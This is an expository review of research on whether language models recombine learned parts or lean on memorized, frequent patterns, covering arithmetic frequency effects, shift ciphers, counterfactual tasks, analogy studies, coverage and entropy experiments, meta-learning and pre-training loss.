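With two exemplars in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher with the most common numbers in the Pile, its training text, than with the least common. It must therefore have got at least 78% right with the most common numbers and at most 22% with the least common. On addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Sixteen exemplars hardly changed either gap. Even the least common numbers appear in the Pile millions of times, so GPT-J had plenty of opportunity to learn about them.

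GPT-J's accuracy on arithmetic varied with how often a single number in the problem appeared in its training text. This weakens the case against memorization in GPT-3, which rested on a search of GPT-3's training text for the exact sums in the test. Razeghi and colleagues point out that such a search misses simpler influences, such as the frequency of one number. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between frequent and infrequent cases grew to 90 points when they ranked problems by how often the first number and the answer occurred within a few words of each other.

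They make no causal claim, and common numbers may simply be easier to multiply, since they tend to be small or round. People also find it easier to multiply by 2 or 10. Each tenth contains only about ten numbers, so a few easy ones could make a large difference. A number's size can't explain everything, because GPT-J's accuracy with 23 and with 24 differed by more than 20 points. But to show that frequency was the cause, someone would have to change how often a number occurs in the training text and retrain the model, as Karmim and colleagues did with facts about invented people.

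The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers also depends on how well the model can do the task. With 16 exemplars, GPT-J had no gap when converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, because it got every answer right. When converting years to months, it got 57% right and had a gap of 59 points. Two smaller models from the same family were less accurate at arithmetic, and their correct answers mostly involved common numbers. Later base models may no longer show the effect on easy problems, since a model that gets every simple sum right, as Llama 3 did, can't have a gap.

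### Common and rare ciphers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) controls for difficulty by comparing common and rare versions of the same task. One task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Anyone who can decode a shift of 13 can also decode a shift of 12, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common online.

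McCoy and colleagues found that the three most common cipher shifts in a large scrape of the web were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and online message boards use 13 by convention. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode 100 ordinary sentences at every possible shift. Each prompt named the shift and gave an example. The table shows the percentage of sentences each model decoded correctly.

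| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 82 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 76 |
| 13 | 21 | 50 or more |
| Any other | 0 | Less than 3 |

Difficulty can't explain these results. If anything, a shift of 2 should be easier than a shift of 3, because it requires less counting. Reading tokens instead of letters can't explain them either, since that applies to every shift and both models could spell almost any word in a separate test. GPT-4 had probably learned something like a separate table of letters for each common shift, without learning the rule that generates all the tables. Its better performance with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, the most common shift in the scrape, doesn't fit this explanation as well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from the scrape.

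The same paper found that GPT-4 also did better on common versions of other tasks than on rare ones. Pig Latin, a children's code, moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". GPT-4 translated 39% of sentences into Pig Latin correctly, but only 13% into an invented version that adds "uv" instead. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

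When GPT-4 decoded a cipher incorrectly, its answer was often still fluent. One message, encoded by shifting each letter 8 places in the alphabet, should have come out as "But this time, there may also be another reason." GPT-4 gave "Say what you, think and then be silent." To test whether GPT-4 was biased toward likely text, McCoy and colleagues replaced some of the words in ordinary sentences with improbable ones and then shuffled the word order. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if the answer was a jumble of words.

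This second effect, the preference for likely answers, is weaker evidence against a rule than the difference between shifts. A person decoding by hand who can't quite make out a letter will also guess from the rest of the sentence. The preference shows that the model was unsure, but it could have been applying a rule unreliably. The gap between shifts of 2 and 3 is harder to explain this way, because the answers were the same sentences for both shifts.

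Both models had also gone through post-training. McCoy and colleagues attribute the effects to pre-training because it is by far the longer phase. That explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

A year later, the same team tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show …*). It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Older models had been much worse at using the second letters.

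The gap came back on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the hidden sentence was an ordinary one, but did better with 13 when the sentence was less likely. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher (a shift of 12) than on the common one (13), even where it was equally accurate. A person who knew the rule but had practiced only one version of it would behave the same way. However, the improvement is weak evidence about pre-training, because o1-preview differed from earlier models mainly in its later training.

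Likely words can also cause errors when a model writes out its steps. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. GPT-4o described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo", so the model seems to have switched to a real word partway through.

Several models from 2024 and early 2025 still had trouble with uncommon shifts in shift ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own instructions for a task. On shift ciphers, the instructions helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. This suggests that those shifts had the most room for improvement, but the models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

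### Familiar tasks with altered rules

The cipher prompts specified the shift, but a model might still misinterpret an unusual request. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) included a check for this. The study changed a convention in each of 11 tasks that models did well and called the new versions counterfactual tasks. One of them changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where there is no digit 9 and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 25 and 37 in base 9, you add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it is 62.

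The check is a much easier question that still depends on the new convention. For addition, the model has to give the next number after a given one. The number after 18 in base 9 is 20, so a model that answers 19 has misunderstood or ignored the base. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on two-digit sums when it wrote out its steps.

| Base | No exemplars | 16 exemplars | Next-number check |
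|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually understood what base 9 was but still got most of the sums wrong. The check of its understanding was not perfect, but imperfect understanding isn't enough to explain the failures. If GPT-4 had made a mistake in one column out of ten, it would still have got about 81% of two-column sums right.

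Familiarity fits GPT-4's scores in bases other than 10 better than difficulty does, because bases 8 and 16 are more common than bases 9 and 11. Difficulty could explain some loss of accuracy, since base 11 needs an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer. But base 16 needs six extra digits, and without exemplars GPT-4 did better in it than in base 11. It also did better in base 8 than in base 9, though 9 is closer to 10.

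The method a model uses may affect how much harder the altered task is. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) represents addition in base 8 as converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. A model that works this way has more chances to make a mistake, but it doesn't need to convert, because column addition works directly in any base. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar case in music, where a model might recall a melody in its usual key and then transpose it. They argue that needing the extra step may itself be a sign that the model has overlearned the usual version.

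The 16 exemplars closed most of the gap in base 9. Base 9 has more than 5,000 possible two-digit sums, so GPT-4 could not have looked up the answers. But the exemplars included worked steps, which showed the model how to carry, much as the SCAN prompts had shown models how to break up a command. An 11-point gap remained, and the scores had begun to level off.

GPT-4's results on longer sums also suggest that it had some method. Without examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 98% on two-digit sums to 83% on four-digit sums in base 10, and from 39% to 15% in base 9. If errors are independent, the base-9 scores for two, three and four digits imply about 62%, 69% and 62% accuracy per column, which looks more like a bad procedure applied at every length than no procedure. Wu and colleagues instead take the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization.

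GPT-4 also did worse on unfamiliar versions of other tasks. It correctly predicted the output of 74% of programs in Python, which numbers the items in a list from 0. For an imaginary version of the language that numbers them from 1, it got 25%, although it passed the check that it understood the new numbering 91% of the time. It could tell whether a chess opening was legal 88% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped places. Guessing would give 50%. It was always right when asked where the bishops and knights started in the altered game. On logic problems, its accuracy fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

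Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have both general skill and memorized procedures. On most altered tasks, GPT-4 and the other models did better than chance, and models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suspect that people would also do worse on the altered tasks in a hurry and could manage with enough time. That is probably true of base 9 and less obviously true of rotated drawings or retuned guitars. The studies of analogies did test people, and how the models compared with them became the main point in dispute.

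### The dispute over analogies

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and university students several kinds of analogy problem. In one, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Harder versions reverse the letters, double them or ask the solver to apply the rule to something other than letters. If "a b c" changes to "a b d", then "cold cool warm" should presumably become "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on the letter problems, and largely the same kinds of problem were hard for both.

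GPT-3 beat the average student on the digit matrices, which Webb and colleagues invented for their study. These are 3 × 3 grids of numbers in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in the last cell. Since the puzzles were new, GPT-3 could not have memorized them. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without being trained on them. They tested text-davinci-003, a version that had gone through post-training with human feedback, so even if they are right, the result can't be credited to pre-training alone.

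Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter problems of this kind had been discussed online, and wrote new ones with a shuffled alphabet that began "x y l k w b f z t n j r q a". The prompt listed the whole alphabet, so a solver only had to use the new order. Hodel and West also changed the step from one place to two, so "x y l k" changes to "x y l b", and "t n j r" should change to "t n j a". GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of problem. It did well only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, which don't require finding a letter that isn't already in the string.

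Hodel and West tested 121 students, who did about as well with the shuffled alphabet as with the ordinary one. Webb, to whom they had shown the problems beforehand, had expected people to find the shuffled alphabet much harder too.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison, with 263 people on the letter problems. They used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, as well as invented alphabets of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People's scores stayed fairly level as the alphabet became stranger, but the models' scores dropped, even though the models could generally identify which letter came before or after another in the new alphabets.

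The contrast was much weaker on harder problems. When problems combined the rule with three further changes, such as reversed order and doubled letters, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%, and neither score varied much between alphabets. People were therefore robust to changes of alphabet only on problems they could solve.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to Hodel and West, and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that the shuffled alphabets tested counting as well as analogy, because moving two places along an unfamiliar alphabet requires finding a letter's position in a list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. Webb and his colleagues gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to find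 the letters' positions, and it did about as well as people, while ordinary GPT-4 did significantly worse. When the version with code was right, it usually explained the rule correctly.

This shows that GPT-4 could recognize the analogy in an unfamiliar alphabet, but it is less clear that counting had been the only problem. The prompt for ordinary GPT-4 asked for only the answer, whereas the version with code typically wrote out its reasoning at length. Either the code or the written reasoning could have raised the score. The reply also tested GPT-4, so it can't show that GPT-3, the subject of the original claim, had the same ability.

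Lewis and Mitchell report another result that counting does not readily explain. They either moved the empty cell in the digit matrices from its usual place at the bottom right or replaced the digits with symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Solver | Original | Symbols instead of digits | Empty cell moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 48.0 |
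| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |

GPT-4 could say where the empty cell was in all nine positions, yet its score fell by 33 points when the cell was moved. In the original layout, the answer is also what comes next in the text, which suits a model trained to continue text. The other change, using unfamiliar symbols, made almost no difference. This supports Webb and colleagues, because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't relying on associations between particular digits. The models seem to have learned patterns that extend to unfamiliar symbols but still depend on a familiar layout.

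### Children, adults and newer models

Average scores can hide this sort of difference. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave simple letter problems to adults, children aged seven to nine and four newer models. They applied the same rules to the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols, and always showed the list in order. These are the average scores, in percent.

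| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did far better than the children on the Latin alphabet but much worse on the symbols. The children made more mistakes overall, but about as many with symbols they had never used as with letters they used every day. For systematic generalization, this consistency matters more than the highest score. The models were given the names of the Greek letters spelled out, while the children saw the letters themselves, but the models also had a worked example that the people did not.

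Stevenson and colleagues checked whether the models could find the next or previous item in each list. Claude 3.5 did this well, with little difference between the three lists, so trouble with the order of the symbols does not explain why it lost 22 points on the analogies. Llama 3.1 did have trouble with the order, as Webb and colleagues' explanation would predict. Both explanations of the failures may therefore be right, for different models.

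The models in this study had to answer in at most ten tokens, so their scores are closer to what a model can do without written steps than with them. The adults and children could think for as long as they liked. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes another study in which Claude 3 matched people on one kind of analogy, while GPT-4 and the largest Llama model did not. It cautions that this result comes from a single experimental setup.

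Newer small models can still be worse at going backward than forward, even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that after seeing two examples, two small open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, could usually replace the last letter of a string with the next letter of the alphabet. They were worse at replacing the first letter with the previous one. On that task, the Gemma model always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 24% of the time. Going back one letter is no more complicated than going forward one, but text lists the alphabet forward far more often than backward.

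## Is scale enough when the training data cover the combinations?

Researchers disagree about what to do if models do best with the numbers, ciphers and layouts that were common in their training text. Some expect larger models and more data to be enough. Others think the mix of data matters more than the amount, and still others want to change what training rewards or how the network is built.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the techniques behind modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. This general case for scale extends to recombination. Ordinary text is full of new combinations, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting text should eventually get these right too, without anyone having to identify the parts in advance.

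Researchers who emphasize coverage argue that the training data only have to include enough combinations of the right kinds for the general rule to be easier to learn than a list of combinations. They are replying to the usual objection that combinations multiply too fast for any training set to contain them all. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs already allow a billion sentences of the form "dogs chase cats".

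For the same arithmetical reason, other researchers build the structure of the task into the network. Yilun Du and Leslie Kaelbling, for example, subtitled a 2024 paper *A Single Model is Not All You Need*. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument also supports this approach, since they wanted a mechanism that guarantees systematicity. The looped models that share layers between the two steps of a two-hop question are a modest example.

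Another option is to change what training rewards. Training on reversed text helped with the reversal curse because it trained models in the direction they were missing. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who designed SCAN, have applied the same idea by training models directly on recombination.

### Learning from a small share of the combinations

The best evidence that scale can be enough comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of tasks from a stock of M modules, with each task combining up to K of them. In the main family, each module is a table of numbers. To make a task, the researchers pick some modules, multiply each by a number between 0.5 and 1, and add them together. The sum becomes the middle layer of a small network, the teacher, which turns an input x into an output:

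`output = Ω × ReLU( Σ_k z_k × Θ_k × x )`

Here Θ_k is a module, z_k is its multiplier, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final table that all tasks share. A second network, the student, receives x and a description of the task and must produce the same output. It is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers with no special mechanism for combining parts.

The test tasks use combinations of modules that the student has not trained on. There are 560 ways to pick three modules out of 16 and about 906,000 ways to pick six out of 32, even before setting the multipliers. Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of training tasks by adding modules, allowing more modules per task, and holding out a smaller share of the tasks. Students did better on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grew, and the number of training tasks they needed rose more slowly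 than the number of possible tasks.

Given enough training tasks, larger students also did better. They might not have, because a larger network has more room to memorize, and the largest fine-tuned T5 models had often done no better than the small ones on new combinations. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the students reproduced the correct outputs almost perfectly when the description listed the modules or named them in a sentence. Their R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the student accounts for, was 1.00 in those cases and 0.97 when the description consisted only of worked examples. The main findings also held in a second family of tasks, in which the student had to learn how an agent in a grid world should act under different combinations of rewards.

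The paper includes a proof that a general solution need not be large. For any teacher of this kind, there is a multilayer perceptron that stays within an error of ε and whose number of neurons is of the order of

`1/√ε + M`

Going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960 but at most roughly doubles the number of neurons that the general solution needs. A network that memorized every task would need capacity for each one. As the number of tasks grows, the general solution therefore becomes far simpler than memorization, and other research suggests that training tends to find simple solutions. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show that training will find this one. Allen-Zhu argues more generally that whether a solution can be learned matters far more than whether it exists.

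### What the training tasks have to cover

These successes depended on which combinations the student saw. Every module has to appear in some training task, and the modules must not split into separate groups that never appear together. Suppose a learner hears "brown" and "black" only with "dog" and "cat", and "big" and "small" only with "truck" and "bus". All eight words are familiar, but no phrase connects the two groups, so the learner would have to guess what "big dog" means. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for their main family of tasks, guessing is unavoidable in such cases. Different teachers can agree on every training task and disagree on the tasks that mix the groups, so the student can't determine from the training data which teacher is right.

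Students trained on disconnected groups did worse. Performance also suffered when a few modules appeared rarely, but not when a few appeared much more often than the rest. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can easily memorize the few tasks containing a rare module without learning what the module does in general.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about image recognition. In its controlled experiments, more diverse combinations in the training data improved generalization, but more data alone did not. The pre-trained vision models DINO and CLIP recognized new combinations better than chance but far from perfectly.

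Both studies also examined the networks' internal representations. When a student in the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues generalized well, a linear formula could identify the task's modules from its internal state. When a student failed, this information was missing from its deeper layers, even if the input had listed the modules. Uselis and colleagues found that broad coverage led networks to represent an image as a sum of separate concepts. These findings are closer than test scores to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because they concern the parts of the representation. But being able to recover the parts with a formula does not show that the network uses them, and the network's design does not guarantee that they will be there.

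The paper's first version, in July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The later title added "can", which fits the results better because scale worked only when the tasks met the coverage conditions.

### Is web text like this?

Pre-training on web text differs from these experiments in several ways, most of which make recombination harder. Redhardt and colleagues knew what the modules were, so they could check whether the training tasks covered them. Nobody has a list of modules for English, let alone for everything people write about. The researchers consider it an open question which real-world data would meet their conditions.

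Web text also has many rare parts, the kind of imbalance that hurt the students. Collecting more text provides more examples of any given rare word, but it also brings in words and facts that are rarer still. A larger scrape of the web should therefore improve coverage of any particular topic without ever completing it. This would explain why GPT-4 could decode ciphers with the usual shifts and hardly any others, although its training text presumably included some examples of the rest.

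The tests were easier in other ways too. Each description specified its task completely, whereas a prompt often leaves the model to work out what the user wants. Redhardt and colleagues counted an R² above 0.95 as success, which is much more lenient than requiring an exact match. The unseen tasks contained no more modules than the maximum allowed in training, so the experiments didn't test longer problems. The modules in the main family of tasks all act at once, by addition, but in a two-hop question the model needs the result of the first step before it can begin the second.

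On harder tasks, adding data has helped without solving the problem. *-CFQ* (2020), an early study of how training size affects a compositional task, kept model size and the number of training steps fixed. Larger training sets continued to reduce errors on new combinations, but the combinations remained difficult at every training size. For a two-hop task, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) reports that the amount of training data a model needed grew as a power of the number of distinct symbols. That is much slower than exponential growth, but a vocabulary as large as a natural language's would still require a lot of data.

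### How much a part has to vary

It may not be enough for each part to appear somewhere. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, show this with a modified version of SCAN that has eight verbs. Every command joins two phrases, as in "squat twice and crawl opposite left". In the training commands with "and", one verb, say "jump", never appears in the first phrase. In the test commands it always does. (For commands with "after", the two sides are reversed.)

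The researchers then varied the mix of verbs in the other phrase and measured it by its entropy,

`H = −Σ_v p(v) × log2 p(v)`

where p(v) is the share of phrases that use the verb v. If the phrase always contains "jump", H is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common, H is 3, its maximum. Even then the test is out-of-distribution, because "jump" is still missing from the first phrase.

Wold and colleagues trained three standard designs, a Transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, and accuracy rose with entropy for all of them. All three could generalize at high entropy but did badly when H was 1. A plausible reason is that when the second phrase nearly always contains "jump", training does little to make a network represent the verb separately from its position.

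Entropy does not measure everything that matters about the mix. The researchers increased entropy either by making the other seven verbs gradually more common or by introducing them one at a time. The table compares two mixes with the same entropy, H = 2.

| How often each verb fills the second phrase | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Jump" about 63%, the other seven about 5% each | Close to 100% |
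| "Jump" and three others 25% each, the remaining four never | About 80% |

The Transformer did better when its training data included every verb in that position, even if most were rare there. The recurrent and convolutional networks showed no such improvement.

Doubling the number of different training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference when entropy stayed the same. Wold and colleagues also noticed, while choosing settings, that larger models did no better, and they conclude that neither more examples nor more parameters would solve the low-entropy cases. The conclusion about parameters is too strong, because their networks had at most a few million parameters and no pre-training. On SCAN's "add jump" split, pre-training had turned near-total failure into near-perfect accuracy. The experiment does show that adding training examples can fail to improve results when the mix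 remains monotonous.

One network solved the task at every level of entropy, including zero. Its design treats all verbs as interchangeable, so anything it learns about "run" applies automatically to "jump". This result is the best evidence here for changing the architecture. But someone has to tell the network which words are verbs, and specialized designs of this sort have generally done well on SCAN and poorly on broader tasks.

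### Full coverage and no generalization

In some experiments, models saw every part in every position and still failed completely. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small Transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of six letters in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026). In one set of tasks, each of six functions was a random lookup table that replaced every letter with another. The input named the functions in order, and the test used sequences absent from training. The researchers compared direct models, which learned to output only the final string, with step-by-step models, which also learned to write the string after each function.

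They assigned 80% of the sequences to training at random, so the functions were spread evenly over the positions. The direct models learned the training sequences perfectly and could apply them to new strings at least 90% of the time. On new sequences they got nothing right, even with only two functions, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

Direct models seemed to do much better with a second set of functions, which includes sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and returning the most frequent letter. Different sequences of these functions often produce the same output, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. For example, sorting a string, keeping its vowels and returning the most frequent one gives the same letter as keeping the vowels first, then sorting them and returning the most frequent one. A model that has learned one sequence therefore already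 has the right answers for the other.

To see how much this overlap mattered, they grouped all sequences that gave the same output for at least 1% of strings, then controlled how many groups the training and test sets shared. Direct models got 4% of test items right when the sets shared no groups and 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training. When they instead counted sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of strings, accuracy was 84% even with supposedly no sharing, because this stricter criterion missed many partial overlaps.

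A model may still need some compositional knowledge to recognize that an unfamiliar sequence of functions is equivalent to a familiar one. For instance, it may have learned that sorting makes no difference before certain other functions. But it evidently could not produce an overall function it had never seen, which is the more useful ability.

Accuracy also fell when certain functions were common in a given position during training but rare there in the test. It fell steadily as the mismatch grew, for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models also did worse on sequences much longer or shorter than those they had trained on. With lookup tables, however, only the step-by-step models could use the training data's coverage to answer new sequences correctly.

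Differences between the tasks may help reconcile this result with the success of Redhardt and colleagues. Their student networks could add up all the modules at once, whereas a direct model has to work out an intermediate string without writing it down. The number of parts also differed. With only six functions, a network can memorize each short sequence separately, and Redhardt and colleagues found that generalization improved when there were too many tasks for that. Pruthi and colleagues saw similar trends in Transformers with 12 layers instead of three, but they did not greatly increase the number of functions.

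They did test whether equivalence affects pre-trained models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems that includes several differently written programs for the same job. Accuracy improved considerably when the fine-tuning examples included other programs that did the same jobs as the test programs, and only slightly when they did not. Replacing the programs' names with random strings did not change this pattern. The programs differ in many ways, so equivalence is not the only possible explanation, but the result suggests that a test on unseen programs can overstate how well a model handles unseen computations.

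### Training on a stream of small grammars

If ordinary training lets a network succeed by memorizing, one solution is to keep changing what it would have to memorize. Lake and Baroni did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). Mondorf and colleagues, who later adapted the method for Compositional-ARC, describe how it works.

Each training item, called an episode, has its own small grammar. In one episode, "dax" might mean a green circle, "zup" a red circle, and "dax fep" three green circles. From these, the network has to work out that "zup fep" means three red circles. In the next episode, "dax" may mean something else, so the network can't rely on the previous grammar and has to infer the new rules from the examples and combine them. It also has to copy out the answers to the examples it was given, which helps.

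After training on 100,000 such grammars, a Transformer could interpret new instructions in new grammars about as systematically as people did. This is an impressive answer to the claim that networks cannot be systematic without built-in symbols. However, the Transformer resembled people partly because Lake and Baroni added systematic noise to its training that imitates the biases people show when they learn such grammars.

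One can object that the test closely resembles the training. The grammar is new in each test episode, but the network has seen 100,000 puzzles of the same kind. It has learned to recombine words in small artificial grammars, which does not mean it could recombine facts or steps in an argument. Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS, but according to Mondorf and colleagues these tests used familiar words in new combinations, and on COGS the harder problem has been new sentence structures. But people also get a lot of practice at learning new words from a few examples, so practice alone does not disqualify the result.

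Compositional-ARC shows that the method works outside language. Mondorf and colleagues tested models on puzzles whose examples showed three rules only one at a time and in pairs. They also ran an easier version, in which the examples showed all three rules acting together and the model only had to repeat the transformation. The table gives the percentage of grids each model got exactly right.

| Model | Examples show all three rules together | Examples show single rules and pairs |
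|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| 8B model specialized for such puzzles | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, with extra training on the test puzzles' examples | Not tested | 78.2 |
| Small network trained on changing rules | 99.9 | 78.3 |

Results on the easier version help explain why the general-purpose models failed. GPT-4o usually couldn't reproduce a transformation it had just seen three times, so much of its trouble must have come from handling the grids. Difficulty with the grids can't explain o3-mini's results, because it solved nearly two-thirds of the easier puzzles but almost none of those that required combining rules. In more than 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three rules.

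The specialized 8-billion-parameter model is the most informative case. It could handle the grids almost perfectly but combined the rules in fewer than 1% of puzzles, so its size and earlier training were not enough. A little further training on the examples supplied with the test puzzles, which showed the rules singly and in pairs but never all three together, raised its success rate to 78%.

The small network also depended on seeing examples of paired rules. It averaged 87% over four divisions of the data. Without examples of single rules, it still got 75% right, but without examples of pairs, it got 21%. It was therefore much better at extending a combination of two rules to three than at building a combination from separate rules. Removing the copying exercise lowered its score to 69%. The network got 88% with a wider range of movements and colors, so its success was not confined to the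 simplest version of the puzzles.

Changing the grammars changes the data as much as the objective. The network still learns to predict the right output, but the episodes make general rules useful for doing so. In principle, a developer could mix such episodes into ordinary pre-training text, much as Allen-Zhu recommends for two-hop examples. Web text may already contain something similar, since any document that defines its own terms and then uses them is easier to predict for a model that learns from context. Nobody has measured whether web text contains enough such documents.

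### Does a lower loss mean better recombination?

If scale alone were enough, pre-training loss should be a good guide to how well a model recombines what it has learned. OpenAI made this easier to discuss in November 2026, when it published the log-perplexity of its base models. Log-perplexity is another name for loss. For each token of a text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the result is

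`log-perplexity = average of −log(probability)`

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyze these figures for the evaluation organization METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unpublished code from OpenAI. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the right token grew by 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pre-training still has room to improve.

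The fall in loss is less clearly evidence of better recombination. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on an unfamiliar combination, and a model goes from guessing among three possibilities to always being right. Its average loss falls by ln(3)/10,000, or about 0.0001, which is less than a thousandth of the recent annual change. A model could therefore master a new kind of combination with hardly any effect on its loss, or greatly reduce its loss without learning any new kind.

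A defender of scale could reasonably reply that this gets less likely as models improve. Once a model predicts the easy tokens almost perfectly, any further reduction in loss has to come from the difficult ones, which should include unfamiliar combinations. But a model can also reduce its loss on difficult tokens by learning more rare facts.

Allen-Zhu doubts that the usual measures reveal such skills. His argument is mainly about standard benchmarks, but his figures also allow a comparison with perplexity, which falls as loss falls. The table shows ordinary Transformers trained on a trillion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Guessing would score 33% on the two-hop questions.

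| Parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU (%) | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 13.7 | 44.5 | Near chance |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 53.2 | Near chance |
| 8 billion | 9.6 | 60.6 | About 50% |

From the smallest model to the middle one, perplexity and exam scores improved clearly, but the ability to connect two sentences did not. From the middle model to the largest, perplexity improved by a similar amount, and there was some progress on two-hop questions. With only three sizes, these results can support either view of whether scale is enough, because the skill did not improve with every drop in loss but first appeared in the model with the lowest loss.

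Linear models provide stronger evidence for Allen-Zhu's point about benchmarks. They matched or beat Transformers of the same size on the average of 13 standard tests, but were consistently worse at finding a birth year in 500 tokens of text. Models with similar average scores can therefore differ in a basic skill that recombination depends on.

Evidence from large commercial models better supports loss as a predictor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles results in which models with lower base-model perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. This matches the improvement on two-hop questions from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. But it is a correlation across models that differ in many ways besides loss. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer. If so, some of its ability to reason without written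 steps may come from looping, which also helped small networks combine facts, rather than from scale.

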